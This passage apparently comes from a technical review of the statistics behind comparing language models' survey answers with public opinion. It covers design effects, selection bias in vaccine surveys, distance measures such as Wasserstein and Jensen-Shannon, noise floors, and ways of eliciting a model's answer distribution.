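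There is little evidence on how large ρ is in practice. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, checked for correlated judgments in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models. Allowing for any correlation among judgments of the same prompt barely changed the variance, with a median ratio of 1.000 and a 99th percentile below 1.001. Lee concludes that inconclusive comparisons result from small differences between models rather than from correlated judgments.

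But for a given pair of models, over 99.9% of the prompts had only one judgment. When m is 1, the design effect is 1 whatever the correlation, so this test was almost bound to find a design effect close to 1. Lee also grouped the judgments by prompt, not by person, so the test doesn't measure how much votes from the same frequent user resemble one another.

Lee's sensitivity analysis shows how much even a tiny correlation (ρ) between judgments could matter. Detecting a 55–45 preference with 90% probability takes 1,051 independent judgments, or 1,174 if they all form one cluster with a ρ of 0.0001. With a ρ of 0.001, no number is enough, because the cluster can never provide more information than 1,000 independent judgments. A single cluster is a deliberately pessimistic assumption. With 50 ratings per person and a ρ of 0.05, the same comparison would need about 3,600 ratings from 73 people.

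### Global surveys and the Global Representativeness Index

Weighting reduces precision especially sharply when the target population is the whole world. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) scores several international surveys. The index is 1 minus the total variation distance between the sample's demographic composition and the population's, so a perfect match scores 1. The most detailed version uses cells defined by country, gender and age.

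Global Dialogues surveys about 1,000 people per wave on their views of AI, recruiting them online in 50 to 70 countries. The World Values Survey uses probability sampling and has far more respondents but covers fewer countries. The table gives averages over seven waves for these two surveys. The regional surveys, Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro, have scores for one round each, measured against the populations of the regions they cover.

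| Survey | Respondents | Index | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogues | about 1,075 | 0.342 | 3.04 | 189 |
| World Values Survey | about 57,600 | 0.195 | 2.71 | 5,695 |
| Afrobarometer | 53,444 | 0.532 | 2.01 | 16,152 |
| Latinobarómetro | about 19,200 | 0.480 | 2.51 | 5,666 |

A low index is partly unavoidable, because 1,000 people cannot fill 2,699 cells in the right proportions. Even an ideal sample of that size would score only 0.792, and Global Dialogues scores about 43% of that maximum. It scores 0.990 on gender alone, so a survey can match the population almost perfectly on one trait while differing greatly from it in detailed composition. When Hadfield and Konya defined cells by country and urban or rural residence, the average design effect for Global Dialogues was 11.41, because online surveys reach few rural people.

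The index depends only on the size of a sampling error, while the design effect also depends on whether a group is over- or underrepresented. Suppose a group is 10% of the population. A sample with 1% from the group and a sample with 19% are both 9 points off, so both score 0.91 on the index. But the first has a design effect of 1.82 and the second 1.05, so 1,000 respondents give an effective sample size of 550 in the first case and 950 in the second. Oversampling the group wastes some interviews, but undersampling it makes the estimate depend heavily on a few people's answers.

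The effective sample sizes in the table are smaller than the design effects alone imply. For Global Dialogues, 1,075 ÷ 3.04 is about 354, but the reported figure is 189 because Hadfield and Konya also discount for incomplete coverage of the cells. The discounted figure is a less literal measure of precision, because missing cells cause bias of unknown size that recruiting more people from the other cells would not reduce.

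The design effect ignores empty cells, which can make a worse sample look better. Suppose a group is 5% of the population, but none of a survey's 1,000 respondents belong to it. If the respondents all have equal weights, the design effect is 1. If one of the 1,000 came from that group instead, the design effect would rise to 3.4, because that person would have to represent 5% of the population. This may help explain why the World Values Survey has both the lower index and the lower design effect of the two global surveys.

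### Selection bias in the vaccine surveys

A survey can have a low design effect and still be badly wrong. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with official counts of US adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. Such a comparison is rarely possible because most survey questions are about things that nobody counts.

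| Survey | Respondents | Design effect | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 1.4 to 1.5 | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 a wave | 4.4 to 4.8 | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | 1.1 to 1.2 | 4.2 points |

Based on its design effect alone, the Facebook survey had an effective sample size of at least 160,000 people a week. Bradley and colleagues calculated a different effective sample size that includes bias: the size of a simple random sample with the same expected squared error. By that measure, the survey's effective sample size was fewer than 10 people in April 2021. For a yes/no question on which opinion is evenly divided, a random sample of k people has an expected squared error of about 0.25 ÷ k. A 17-point error squared is 0.0289, which gives a k of about 9.

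Very little selection is needed to produce such an error. Bradley and colleagues use an identity in which the error of an unweighted sample mean is the product of three factors:

error = r × √((N − n) ÷ n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of respondents, σ is the standard deviation of the answers, and r is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. With 255 million adults and 250,000 respondents, the middle factor is about 32. If half of adults are vaccinated, σ is 0.5, so an r of about 0.01 produces a 17-point error. Random selection keeps r close to zero. When people decide whether to respond, a larger sample narrows the margin of error but doesn't remove the bias.

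Weighting could not correct this. The Facebook survey weighted on age and gender but not on education or race. People with no more than a high school education were 39% of adults but 21% of its weighted sample. Omitting a trait also tends to keep the weights more equal, so the design effect may have been low partly because the survey corrected for less. But the Household Pulse did weight on education and race, and it was still off by more than 10 points in late May. Recruitment seems to have mattered more. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave by age and gender only, it overestimated by 2 points, while the Facebook survey overestimated by 11 at the same time. However, small surveys are not always accurate, and two of three other small or medium-sized surveys also missed the official figure.

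The problem was worse in India. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) found in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* that the Indian version of the Facebook survey, with about 25,000 responses a week, overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average. Its estimates were typically only as accurate as those from a random sample of 2 people. A probability-based telephone survey of about 2,700 people a week was off by 14 points, which made it as accurate as a random sample of 9.

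Yang and colleagues also found that effective sample sizes were larger when they estimated changes over time or differences between men and women instead of overall levels. If a survey overstates support by 20 points among both men and women, the gap between them is still correct. A developer might therefore trust a biased survey more on which groups disagree than on how many people hold each view. But the errors don't always cancel. In March 2021, the Facebook survey's ranking of US states by vaccination rate correlated at only 0.31 with the official ranking, although the correlation rose to 0.78 by May.

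For most opinion questions, no official count exists, so nobody can calculate the bias or an effective sample size that includes it. The margin of error a developer sees is therefore a lower limit on the real uncertainty.

### How many people a language model is worth

The same conversion from error to sample size works for a language model that simulates survey respondents. If 40% of the public says yes and 60% of the simulated respondents do, the squared error is 0.04. A random sample of about 6 people would have the same squared error on average. If the model were off by 5 points instead of 20, the equivalent sample would be nearly 100 people.

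Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, turn this idea into a measurement over many questions. They have a model answer questions that people have already answered, and compute a confidence interval for each question from the first k responses. As k grows, the intervals shrink around the model's own average and begin to miss the human average. They choose the largest k for which the intervals miss the human average on few enough questions. For 95% coverage, the limit is 2.5% of questions, half of the permitted 5%, to allow for sampling error in the human data. An ordinary interval around a biased average may miss too often at any value of k, so they also widen the intervals by a set factor and divide k by that factor at the end.

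For yes/no questions, they prove that the resulting number is roughly inversely proportional to the chi-squared divergence between the human and simulated answers. This is the same formula as in Kish's design effect, applied to people's answers instead of their demographic traits. The number reflects the divergence on the model's worst questions because the intervals have to succeed on nearly all questions.

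Huang and colleagues tested eight models, the newest being GPT-5 mini. On 385 questions from OpinionQA, GPT-4o did best, and its answers were about as informative as those of 58 people. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models predicted the share of students who would answer correctly, no model was more informative than about 20 students. A random sample of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 points on a yes/no question, so these models were poor substitutes for even a small survey. Generating a million responses would not have helped, because more responses reduce only the random variation in a model's answers.

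The OpinionQA figure concerns averages. Huang and colleagues converted the five options to scores from −1 to 1 and tried to recover the public's mean score. A model can get the mean right but the spread of answers wrong, so it could be worth considerably less than 58 as a source of full distributions.

### Why finer targets are noisier

A survey large enough to estimate a national average may be far too small for subgroups. In a representative sample of 1,000, a group making up 2% of the population has about 20 members, so the margin of error for that group is roughly 22 points. Pollsters can recruit extra people from the group and then weight them down in the national estimate. The table compares three ways to divide 1,000 interviews.

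| Interviews with the 2% group | Design effect | National margin | Group's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (proportional) | 1.00 | 3.1 points | 22 points |
| 125 (square-root rule) | 1.10 | 3.3 points | 8.8 points |
| 400 | 1.60 | 3.9 points | 4.9 points |

Hadfield and Konya offer the square-root rule as an alternative target for designing surveys. It allocates interviews in proportion to the square root of each group's population share. Here it makes the group's estimate much more precise and adds only 0.2 points to the national margin of error. A developer who plans to check a model against a small group should set this allocation before the survey, since weighting afterward cannot add interviews.

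Partial pooling can also steady a small group's estimate. In *Design Effect Ratios for Bayesian Survey Models*, Lee, Williams and Savitsky (2026) show that, in a simplified case with groups of equal size, pooling protects the group estimates from the survey's design effect but transfers the sensitivity to the overall average. They also reanalyzed a 2019 US survey of early care and education with a 54-parameter model. When they calculated sampling variance from the areas the survey had sampled, 28 parameters needed a correction to their uncertainty, but only one did when they calculated it from states. An estimate for a small group that looks stable can therefore depend on technical choices that a developer never sees.

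A developer who wants to match only the majority answer needs far fewer judgments than one who wants to match the full distribution, but only on lopsided questions. By Lee's formula, 26 independent judgments are enough to detect an 82% majority with 90% probability, while estimating its size to within 3 points takes about 630. For a 55% majority, the two tasks take about the same number, a little over 1,050.

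Estimating one national share to within 3 points takes a simple random sample of at most 1,067 people. A question with five answer options has five shares to estimate, and a standard correction for being 95% sure of all five at once increases the required sample by about 73%. Estimating all five shares to within 3 points for the 2% group could therefore take about 1,840 of its members, or 92,000 people in a survey that does not oversample the group.

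Small samples can also miss rare answers entirely. If 5% of the group holds some view, a sample of 20 members has a 36% chance of including nobody who holds it. The sample's response distribution would then put that view at zero, and a model trained to match it exactly would learn that nobody in the group holds that view.

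## Measuring how far a model's answers are from the public's

A developer who knows the public's response distribution can compare it with the model's, option by option. To rank models or track one model through training, the developer also needs a single number for the gap between the two distributions. Researchers use several measures of this gap, and the choice of measure can change which model appears closer to the public.

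### Four measures of the gap

For each option, let p be the share of the public that chose it and q the share of the model's answers that fall on it. Total variation distance is the smallest share of answers that someone would have to move to turn one distribution into the other:

total variation = ½ Σ|p − q|

The formula halves the sum because each moved answer counts twice, once at the option it leaves and once at the option it joins.

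Kullback-Leibler divergence, the extra penalty under log loss, measures how badly the model's shares predict the public's answers. With base-2 logarithms, its unit is the bit:

Kullback-Leibler = Σp log₂(p ÷ q)

Like log loss, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that somebody holds. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) compares shares of 60%, 35% and 5% with shares of 60%, 40% and 0%. The total variation distance between them is only 0.05, but the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite. The divergence also depends on which distribution comes first. If the model's comes first, it is infinite when the model gives any probability to an answer that nobody in the sample chose, which happens easily in small samples.

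Analysts can avoid an infinite divergence by assigning a small probability to every empty option, but the result then depends on the probability they choose. Suppose the public divides evenly between 1 and 5 on a five-point scale, and a model always answers 1. The divergence is about 4.0 bits if each empty option gets 0.1%, and about 9.0 bits if each gets one in a million.

Jensen-Shannon divergence solves this problem by comparing both distributions with their average, m = (p + q) ÷ 2, which is zero only where p and q both are:

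Jensen-Shannon = ½ Σp log₂(p ÷ m) + ½ Σq log₂(q ÷ m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average information that one answer gives about whether it came from the public or the model, when both sources are equally likely. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 bit if they have no answers in common. Many papers report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which makes small gaps look larger. For example, the best model in the noodle experiment has a divergence of 0.014, which is a distance of 0.12.

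Wasserstein distance is the least total movement of answers, counted in scale steps. Let F(k) be the share of the public that answers k or below, and G(k) the same share for the model. To make the distributions match, a share of answers equal to the gap between F(k) and G(k) has to cross from one side of the boundary above k to the other. Each crossing is one step, so adding up the boundaries gives the total:

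Wasserstein = Σ|F(k) − G(k)|, for k from 1 to K − 1

Here K is the number of options. Dividing the result by K − 1 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Range | Respects the order of options | Effect of a zero probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0 to 1 | No | None |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0 to infinity | No | Can make it infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0 to 1 bit | No | None |
| Wasserstein | 0 to K − 1 steps | Yes | None |

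*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Wasserstein distance because mistaking "strongly agree" for "agree" is a smaller error than mistaking it for "strongly disagree". This reasoning only holds if the options have an order. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) estimates that only about 40% of the answer sets in OpinionQA are properly ordered. One question asks whether men or women in high office are more honest, with the options "men are better", "women are better" and "no difference". In that order, "no difference" is two steps from "men are better" but one step from "women are better", and nothing in the answers justifies the unequal distances. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) uses Wasserstein distance for ordered options and Jensen-Shannon distance for the rest.

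### Three models and a divided public

Suppose again that half of the public answers 1 and half answers 5. One model always answers 3, another always answers 1, and a third is uniform, giving each of the five answers 20% of the time. The table shows how far each model's answers are from the public's, with the best result on each measure in bold.

| Model | Wasserstein | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon | Kullback-Leibler (public first) | Gap between means |
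|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 2 steps | 1 | 1 bit | infinite | **0** |
| Always 1 | 2 steps | **0.5** | **0.31 bits** | infinite | 2 |
| Uniform | **0.8 steps** | 0.6 | 0.40 bits | **1.32 bits** | **0** |

Total variation and Jensen-Shannon penalize a model most for giving answers that nobody holds. The model that always answers 3 does this every time, the uniform model does it 60% of the time, and the model that always answers 1 never does. Neither measure accounts for 3 being closer to 5 than 1 is.

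Wasserstein distance measures how much a model's answers must move to match the public's, so an answer counts for more the farther it has to move. For the uniform model, the 2s and 4s must move one step and the 3s two steps, for a total of 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.8. The other two models tie at 2 because moving every answer two steps takes as much movement as moving half of them four steps.

Kullback-Leibler divergence with the public first is infinite if the model never gives an answer that some people hold, so it is finite only for the uniform model. With the model first, it is 1 bit for the model that always answers 1 and infinite for the other two, because they give answers that nobody holds.

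For a model that always gives the same answer, the Wasserstein distance is the average absolute difference between that answer and each person's, and the total variation distance is the share of people who gave a different answer. Choosing among such models by Wasserstein distance therefore favors the median answer, while choosing by total variation distance favors the most common one.

The choice of measure also affects how well real models appear to do. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested three base models, which are trained only to predict text, on 59 questions about economic issues. The models answered in their own words, either for Americans in general or as a member of one of six groups, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's options. The base models were closer to the real distributions than a uniform answer was in 20 of 21 comparisons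 by Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 by total variation. The largest base model's Wasserstein distance averaged 0.443 steps, against 0.582 for the uniform answer. Its total variation was slightly worse, at 0.274 against 0.271, because its answers were often on the wrong option but close to the right one.

Rare options can cause a similar disagreement between measures. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compares models with human experts on a computer security survey. Agreement looked high by Jensen-Shannon divergence but was much lower for most models by a chi-squared distance, because the models gave too much probability to options that few experts chose. In its usual form, a chi-squared distance squares each gap and divides it by the human share, so errors on rare options count heavily. Suppose the human shares are 50%, 49% and 1%, and the model's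 are 45%, 44% and 11%. One minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The chi-squared distance is about 1.01, which the paper's conversion, 1 ÷ (1 + distance), turns into a score of 0.50.

Many papers report an alignment score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the distance to the largest possible distance. Scores based on different measures are not comparable. The model that always answers 3 scores 0 by total variation but 0.5 by Wasserstein distance, even though no one in the public answers 3. For the same answers, the Wasserstein score is never lower than the total variation score, because no answer can move more than K − 1 steps.

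### Why a matched distribution guarantees a matched mean

The gap between two means is never larger than the Wasserstein distance between the distributions. To see why, take a person who answers j on a scale from 1 to K. That person is part of F(k) for every k from j to K − 1, which is K − j times, so the answer j is K minus the number of times the person is counted. Averaging over everyone gives:

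mean = K − ΣF(k), for k from 1 to K − 1

The same formula gives the model's mean, with G in place of F, so the gap between the two means is |Σ(F(k) − G(k))|. The Wasserstein distance is Σ|F(k) − G(k)|, which takes the absolute value of each term before summing, so positive and negative terms cannot cancel. The gap between the means is therefore at most the Wasserstein distance.

So a Wasserstein distance of zero guarantees identical means, and a distance of 0.1 steps guarantees means within 0.1 of each other. Identical means don't guarantee a Wasserstein distance of zero, because positive and negative differences can cancel. For the model that always answers 3, F(k) − G(k) is 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. These add up to zero, so the means match, but their absolute values add up to a Wasserstein distance of 2. For the model that always answers 1, every term has the same sign, so the mean gap equals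 the Wasserstein distance.

Total variation gives a looser guarantee. An answer on a K-point scale can be off by up to K − 1 steps, so the means can differ by up to K − 1 times the total variation distance. On a five-point scale, a distance of 0.05 means the means can differ by up to 0.2, which happens if 5% of the answers are at one end of the scale when they should be at the other.

### The noise floor

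Even a perfect model would not score zero against a survey, because the survey's shares are themselves estimates. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, give a formula for the score that a perfect model should expect. With n respondents, an option's observed share has a random error with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). The average size of a normally distributed error is √(2 ÷ π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. Adding up the options and halving the total gives:

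expected total variation ≈ ½ × √(2 ÷ (πn)) × Σ√(p(1 − p))

If opinion is evenly spread over five options, each square root in the sum is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4 and the sum is 2, so the formula reduces to √(2 ÷ (πn)). A perfect model would score about 0.056 against 200 respondents and 0.025 against 1,000. For a weighted survey, n should be the effective sample size. The 1,000 respondents in the age example count as 640, which raises the floor from 0.025 to 0.032. The floor also rises if the developer estimates the model's distribution from a limited number of answers. With 200 respondents, using only 200 model answers raises it from 0.056 to 0.080.

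Small groups have much higher floors. *Cultural Misalignment* warns that a group with 15 respondents in the World Values Survey is a less stable target than one with 350. If opinion were evenly spread over five options, the floor would be about 0.21 for the group of 15 and 0.04 for the group of 350.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos checked the formula on 15 waves of the American Trends Panel. They split demographic groups into random halves and measured the total variation distance between the halves. It averaged 0.079 for groups defined by one trait, 0.120 for two traits and 0.147 for three, within 2% of the formula's predictions. A perfect model compared with everyone in the same groups would average about half of these, because the target would have twice as many respondents and only one side of the comparison would be noisy. GPT-4o-mini's errors were 0.212, 0.238 and 0.269, far above those of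 a perfect model. But some of the increase from one trait to three comes from smaller groups rather than worse predictions.

Ignoring the noise floor can produce false findings. In the raw scores, models seemed to do worst on unusual combinations such as Republican atheists, for whom the average error was 0.277. The survey contained few such people, and Rennard and Xypolopoulos attribute 0.099 of the error to sampling noise. The remaining 0.178 is lower than the average error for more typical groups, so the models were not especially bad at representing unusual people.

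Subtracting the floor corrects only approximately for survey error. If a model is 20 points off on an option and the survey is typically 3 points off, the survey's error narrows the gap about as often as it widens it, so the average observed gap stays close to 20 points. Subtracting the whole floor from a bad model's score therefore makes it look slightly better than it is. For a nearly perfect model, most of the score may be survey error.

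Survey averages also contain sampling noise. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares models with average ratings from many societies. The paper splits the respondents in half to estimate the noise, which comes to about a fifth of the variation between societies. Even a perfect model would therefore have a correlation of only about 0.90 with the survey's averages.

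### Testing whether two distributions differ

In *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025) object that the choice of distance measure is arbitrary and that there is no objective threshold for calling a distance large. They propose a statistical test of whether the human and model answers could have come from the same distribution.

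The test starts with a statistic similar to chi-squared, which is large when the share of answers choosing each option differs between the two sets. Hong and colleagues then pool all the answers, shuffle them, split them into two sets of the original sizes, and recalculate the statistic. Repeating this many times shows how large the statistic tends to be when the two sets differ only by chance. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a larger value than the real data, the test rejects the idea that the distributions are the same. As a check, they also use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between F(k) and G(k) and so takes the order of the options into account.

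The researchers applied both tests to GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old model by 2025, on 498 questions that divide Americans. The model answered as a member of various demographic groups, and for every group it failed the shuffling test on at least 75% of the questions.

The approach accounts for sampling noise, but a test result depends on the number of answers as well as the size of the error. With 100 human and 100 model answers, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejects at the 5% level if the largest cumulative gap exceeds 0.19. With 1,000 of each, the threshold is 0.061, and with 10,000 it is 0.019. A model with a gap of 0.10 would pass with 100 answers of each kind but fail with 1,000 or 10,000, so a developer could make a model pass by collecting less data. For the same error, a model will also tend to fail more often on larger demographic groups than on smaller ones.

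Testing still requires choosing a measure, because the test statistic is itself a choice. In the example of the divided public, the largest cumulative gap is 0.5 for the models that always answer 3 or always answer 1, and 0.3 for the uniform model. This ranking matches the one from Wasserstein distance but differs from the one from total variation. A test is therefore more useful alongside a distance, to show whether the distance could be due to chance, than in place of it.

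### How flat answers earn good scores

A model that spreads its answers evenly can get a good alignment score without any knowledge of the public. Suppose the shares of people choosing each of five answers are 25%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 15% in one country, and 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1% in another. An even spread has a Wasserstein alignment score of 0.95 with the first country and 0.65 with the second. A researcher who did not know where the model's answers came from might conclude that it represents the first country much better.

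The final version of *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tests 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3, on 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large census survey on topics such as education, work and health insurance. Many models favored whichever answer was labeled "A", so the researchers averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options. After this correction, the base models gave nearly uniform answers to every question. The answers of models with further training varied more, but all these models were still closer to a uniform distribution than to the US population or that of any state. GPT-4 came closest to the human data, but its answers were nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

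As a result, each model's alignment with a group mostly reflected how evenly that group's answers were spread. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. This offers a simpler explanation for some earlier results. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* had found that models poorly represented widowed people and people aged 65 and over, whose answers were the least even of all the age and marital status groups.

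Newer models have the same problem. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, October 2026) ranked 66 countries and regions by their alignment with OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an openly available model, on the World Values Survey. The model gave a percentage for each option without being told which country to represent. Mongolia came second, ahead of every English-speaking country except the United States, although the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Mongolian opinion being spread almost evenly across the options. The table compares the model's alignment scores with those of a uniform answer, which gives every option the same percentage.

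| Country | Model | Uniform answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 0.092 |
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 0.025 |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 0.017 |

The United States and Mongolia have almost the same score, but the model beats a uniform answer by nearly four times as much for the United States as for Mongolia. Measured as distance, the model's error is 46% smaller than the uniform answer's for the United States, 18% smaller for Mongolia and 7% smaller for Myanmar. Mongolia's second place for this model was an extreme case, since it ranked between 8th and 26th for the five other models that Liu and colleagues tested. The model's answers may still be close to Mongolian opinion, but the score alone cannot distinguish that from two flat distributions that happen to match.

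The opposite confound can arise when a model concentrates its answers on one option, because it will then look best with groups that mostly agree and worst with divided ones. This may be why, in Hong and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5-Turbo failed for more groups on questions where people's answers varied more. Reporting a measure of spread alongside the distance helps to reveal both problems. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing the average variance of the model's answers with that of the human answers.

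### Baselines for an alignment score

The simplest remedy is to report how much better a model does than a uniform answer. SimBench, a benchmark that Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SimBench*, does this across 20 sets of survey and experimental data:

score = 100 × (1 − model's total variation ÷ uniform answer's total variation)

A perfect match scores 100 and a uniform answer scores 0. The formula would divide by zero for a question on which the public's answers are uniform, so Hu and colleagues divide by the uniform answer's average distance over the whole dataset. The best of the 45 models they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. More recent models probably do better. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average total variation of 0.142 when it estimated the public's shares, compared with 0.271 for a uniform answer. That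 would score about 48 by the same formula, though on a different and much narrower set of questions.

A score also needs an upper reference point, which can come from the noise floor or from comparing people with other people. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compares how models and human annotators labelled the debates. Two sets of human labels had a total variation distance of 0.45, while randomized model labels were 0.75 from the human ones. GPT-5's labels were 0.57 from the human ones, which is 60% of the way from random labelling to human agreement, though 0.57 looks poor by itself. A combination of several models, at 0.49, got 87% of the way.

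For a subgroup, a uniform distribution is too easy to beat. The national distribution is a more demanding baseline, since a model that cannot beat it would be more accurate if it ignored the subgroup. In Rennard and Xypolopoulos's data, the average total variation distance between a group and the whole US population was 0.039 for groups defined by gender, 0.071 for party, 0.080 for race and 0.088 for religion. GPT-4o-mini's average error for groups defined by one trait was 0.212, so repeating the national figures for every group would have been much more accurate. GPT-5.5's errors were 34% to 38% lower on the two waves where the researchers tested it, which is probably still not enough to beat the national figures.

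This comparison somewhat favors the baseline, which uses survey results that the models did not have. But a developer who has surveyed the target population does have those results. If the survey is large enough, the developer can also use each demographic group's own answers as the baseline. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) includes such a baseline. The models simulate only about 100 sampled respondents per question, but the paper estimates both the baseline and the human distributions from the full survey, which keeps the small sample's noise out of the target.

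## The answers a model gives and the distribution it can describe

Every measure of distance compares the public's response distribution with the model's, but researchers can obtain the model's distribution in several ways. They can read the probabilities the model assigns to each option as its next word, collect a series of answers, or have the model write down a percentage for each option. The results can differ so much that the same model looks close to the public by one method and further away than a uniform distribution by another.

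### Three readings of one question

Pew asked how important it is to believe in God in order to be good and moral. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, gives the public's answers as 54.8% "important" and 45.2% "not important". The table compares these with an invented model's answers.

| Reading | "Important" | "Not important" | Total variation from the public |
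|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word probabilities | 97% | 3% | 0.42 |
| Separate answers, temperature 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Separate answers, temperature 2 | 85% | 15% | 0.30 |
| Written percentages | 48% | 52% | 0.07 |

The temperature setting controls how randomly the software chooses each word. At a temperature of 1, the software draws words according to the model's own probabilities, so 1,000 separate conversations would produce about 970 answers of "important". At 0, it always chooses the most likely word. At a temperature T above 1, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, which flattens the distribution. Changing the temperature does not change which answer is most common. Matching the public in this example would require a temperature of about 18, and commercial services usually allow no more than 2.

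The written percentages are ordinary text and need not match the model's probabilities when it answers the question itself. In this case, the written percentages are by far the closest to public opinion. But they put "not important" ahead, an answer that users of this model would rarely or never see.

Next-word probabilities take little computation to collect, but they have two practical problems. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) points out that many providers return probabilities for only the few most likely words, so some options may have no recorded probability. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that in models trained to follow instructions, the probabilities of the first word often disagree with the answer in the full reply. Collecting complete replies avoids both problems but takes more computation.

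A series of answers can come from separate conversations or from a single reply, such as a string of 30 letters. These tasks differ because within one reply the model can balance new letters against those it has already written, while in each separate conversation it has no access to its earlier answers.

### The Meister benchmark

Meister and colleagues first posted their benchmark in November 2024, so the models it tested are now old, but it remains the standard comparison of these methods. It uses 100 OpinionQA questions on which American groups disagree, 100 GlobalOpinionQA questions on which countries disagree, and a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. The prompt named a group, such as Democrats, and in some tests also gave that group's real response distributions on five similar questions.

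The researchers began with a test that required no knowledge of public opinion. They told a model the probability that a biased coin would land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. Its next-word probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated ones. The model came much closer when it wrote out 30 flips in one reply or wrote the probabilities as text.

The survey questions showed a similar pattern. The table gives the average total variation distance from the groups' real answers. A uniform distribution scored 0.363.

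| Model | Written percentages | 30 letters in one reply | Next-word probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

When the models' distributions were taken from next-word probabilities, every model did worse than a uniform answer, and GPT-3.5 looked better than GPT-4. When the models wrote percentages instead, every model beat the uniform answer, and GPT-4 looked clearly better than GPT-3.5. The method used to get a distribution from a model can therefore reverse a ranking of models, just as the choice of distance measure can.

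Raising the temperature closed most of the gap for GPT-4, which improved to 0.273, but hardly helped Llama, which scored 0.469. This correction also favored the models, because the researchers used the human answers to choose the best temperature.

On the American and book questions, GPT-4's written percentages had an average distance of 0.204 from each group's actual answers, compared with 0.250 for crowd workers who guessed how the group would answer. Meister and colleagues consider the crowd workers' guesses a weak standard, since people are known to misjudge the opinions of their political opponents.

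### Describing a split without producing one

The gap between the distribution a model can describe and the answers it gives is clearest when each answer comes from a separate conversation. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 separate conversations, and when they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. When told to choose 1 and 5 equally often and never 2, 3 or 4, it always chose 1.

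The same model got the proportions nearly right when it listed 20 answers in one reply, with a distance of at most 0.05 on each of five target distributions. It failed again when the list had only one entry. The longer lists came in almost the same order each time, so they were not random either. The model seems to have produced a pattern with the right proportions rather than 20 independent choices.

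Newer models have the same weakness to different degrees. Across five other models and five targets, separate answers missed the target by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 cases, while lists never missed by more than 0.05. With the 70/30 instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer every time, but GPT-5.4 gave its usual answer only 77% of the time.

Jang and colleagues then had GPT-4o answer each of 100 OpinionQA questions as 100 different personas, which varied in race, sex, age, education, income and party. The combined answers had an average distance of 0.46 from the public's, compared with 0.22 when the model wrote one set of percentages for the whole public. Drawing the personas from the people who had answered each question did not help.

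The model gave the same answer in all 50 conversations for 57 of 100 persona-question pairs. A persona with six traits stands for many people who disagree with one another, so a fixed answer removes the disagreement within its demographic cell. The same consistency would be reasonable for a real individual, who presumably would not change opinion from one minute to the next.

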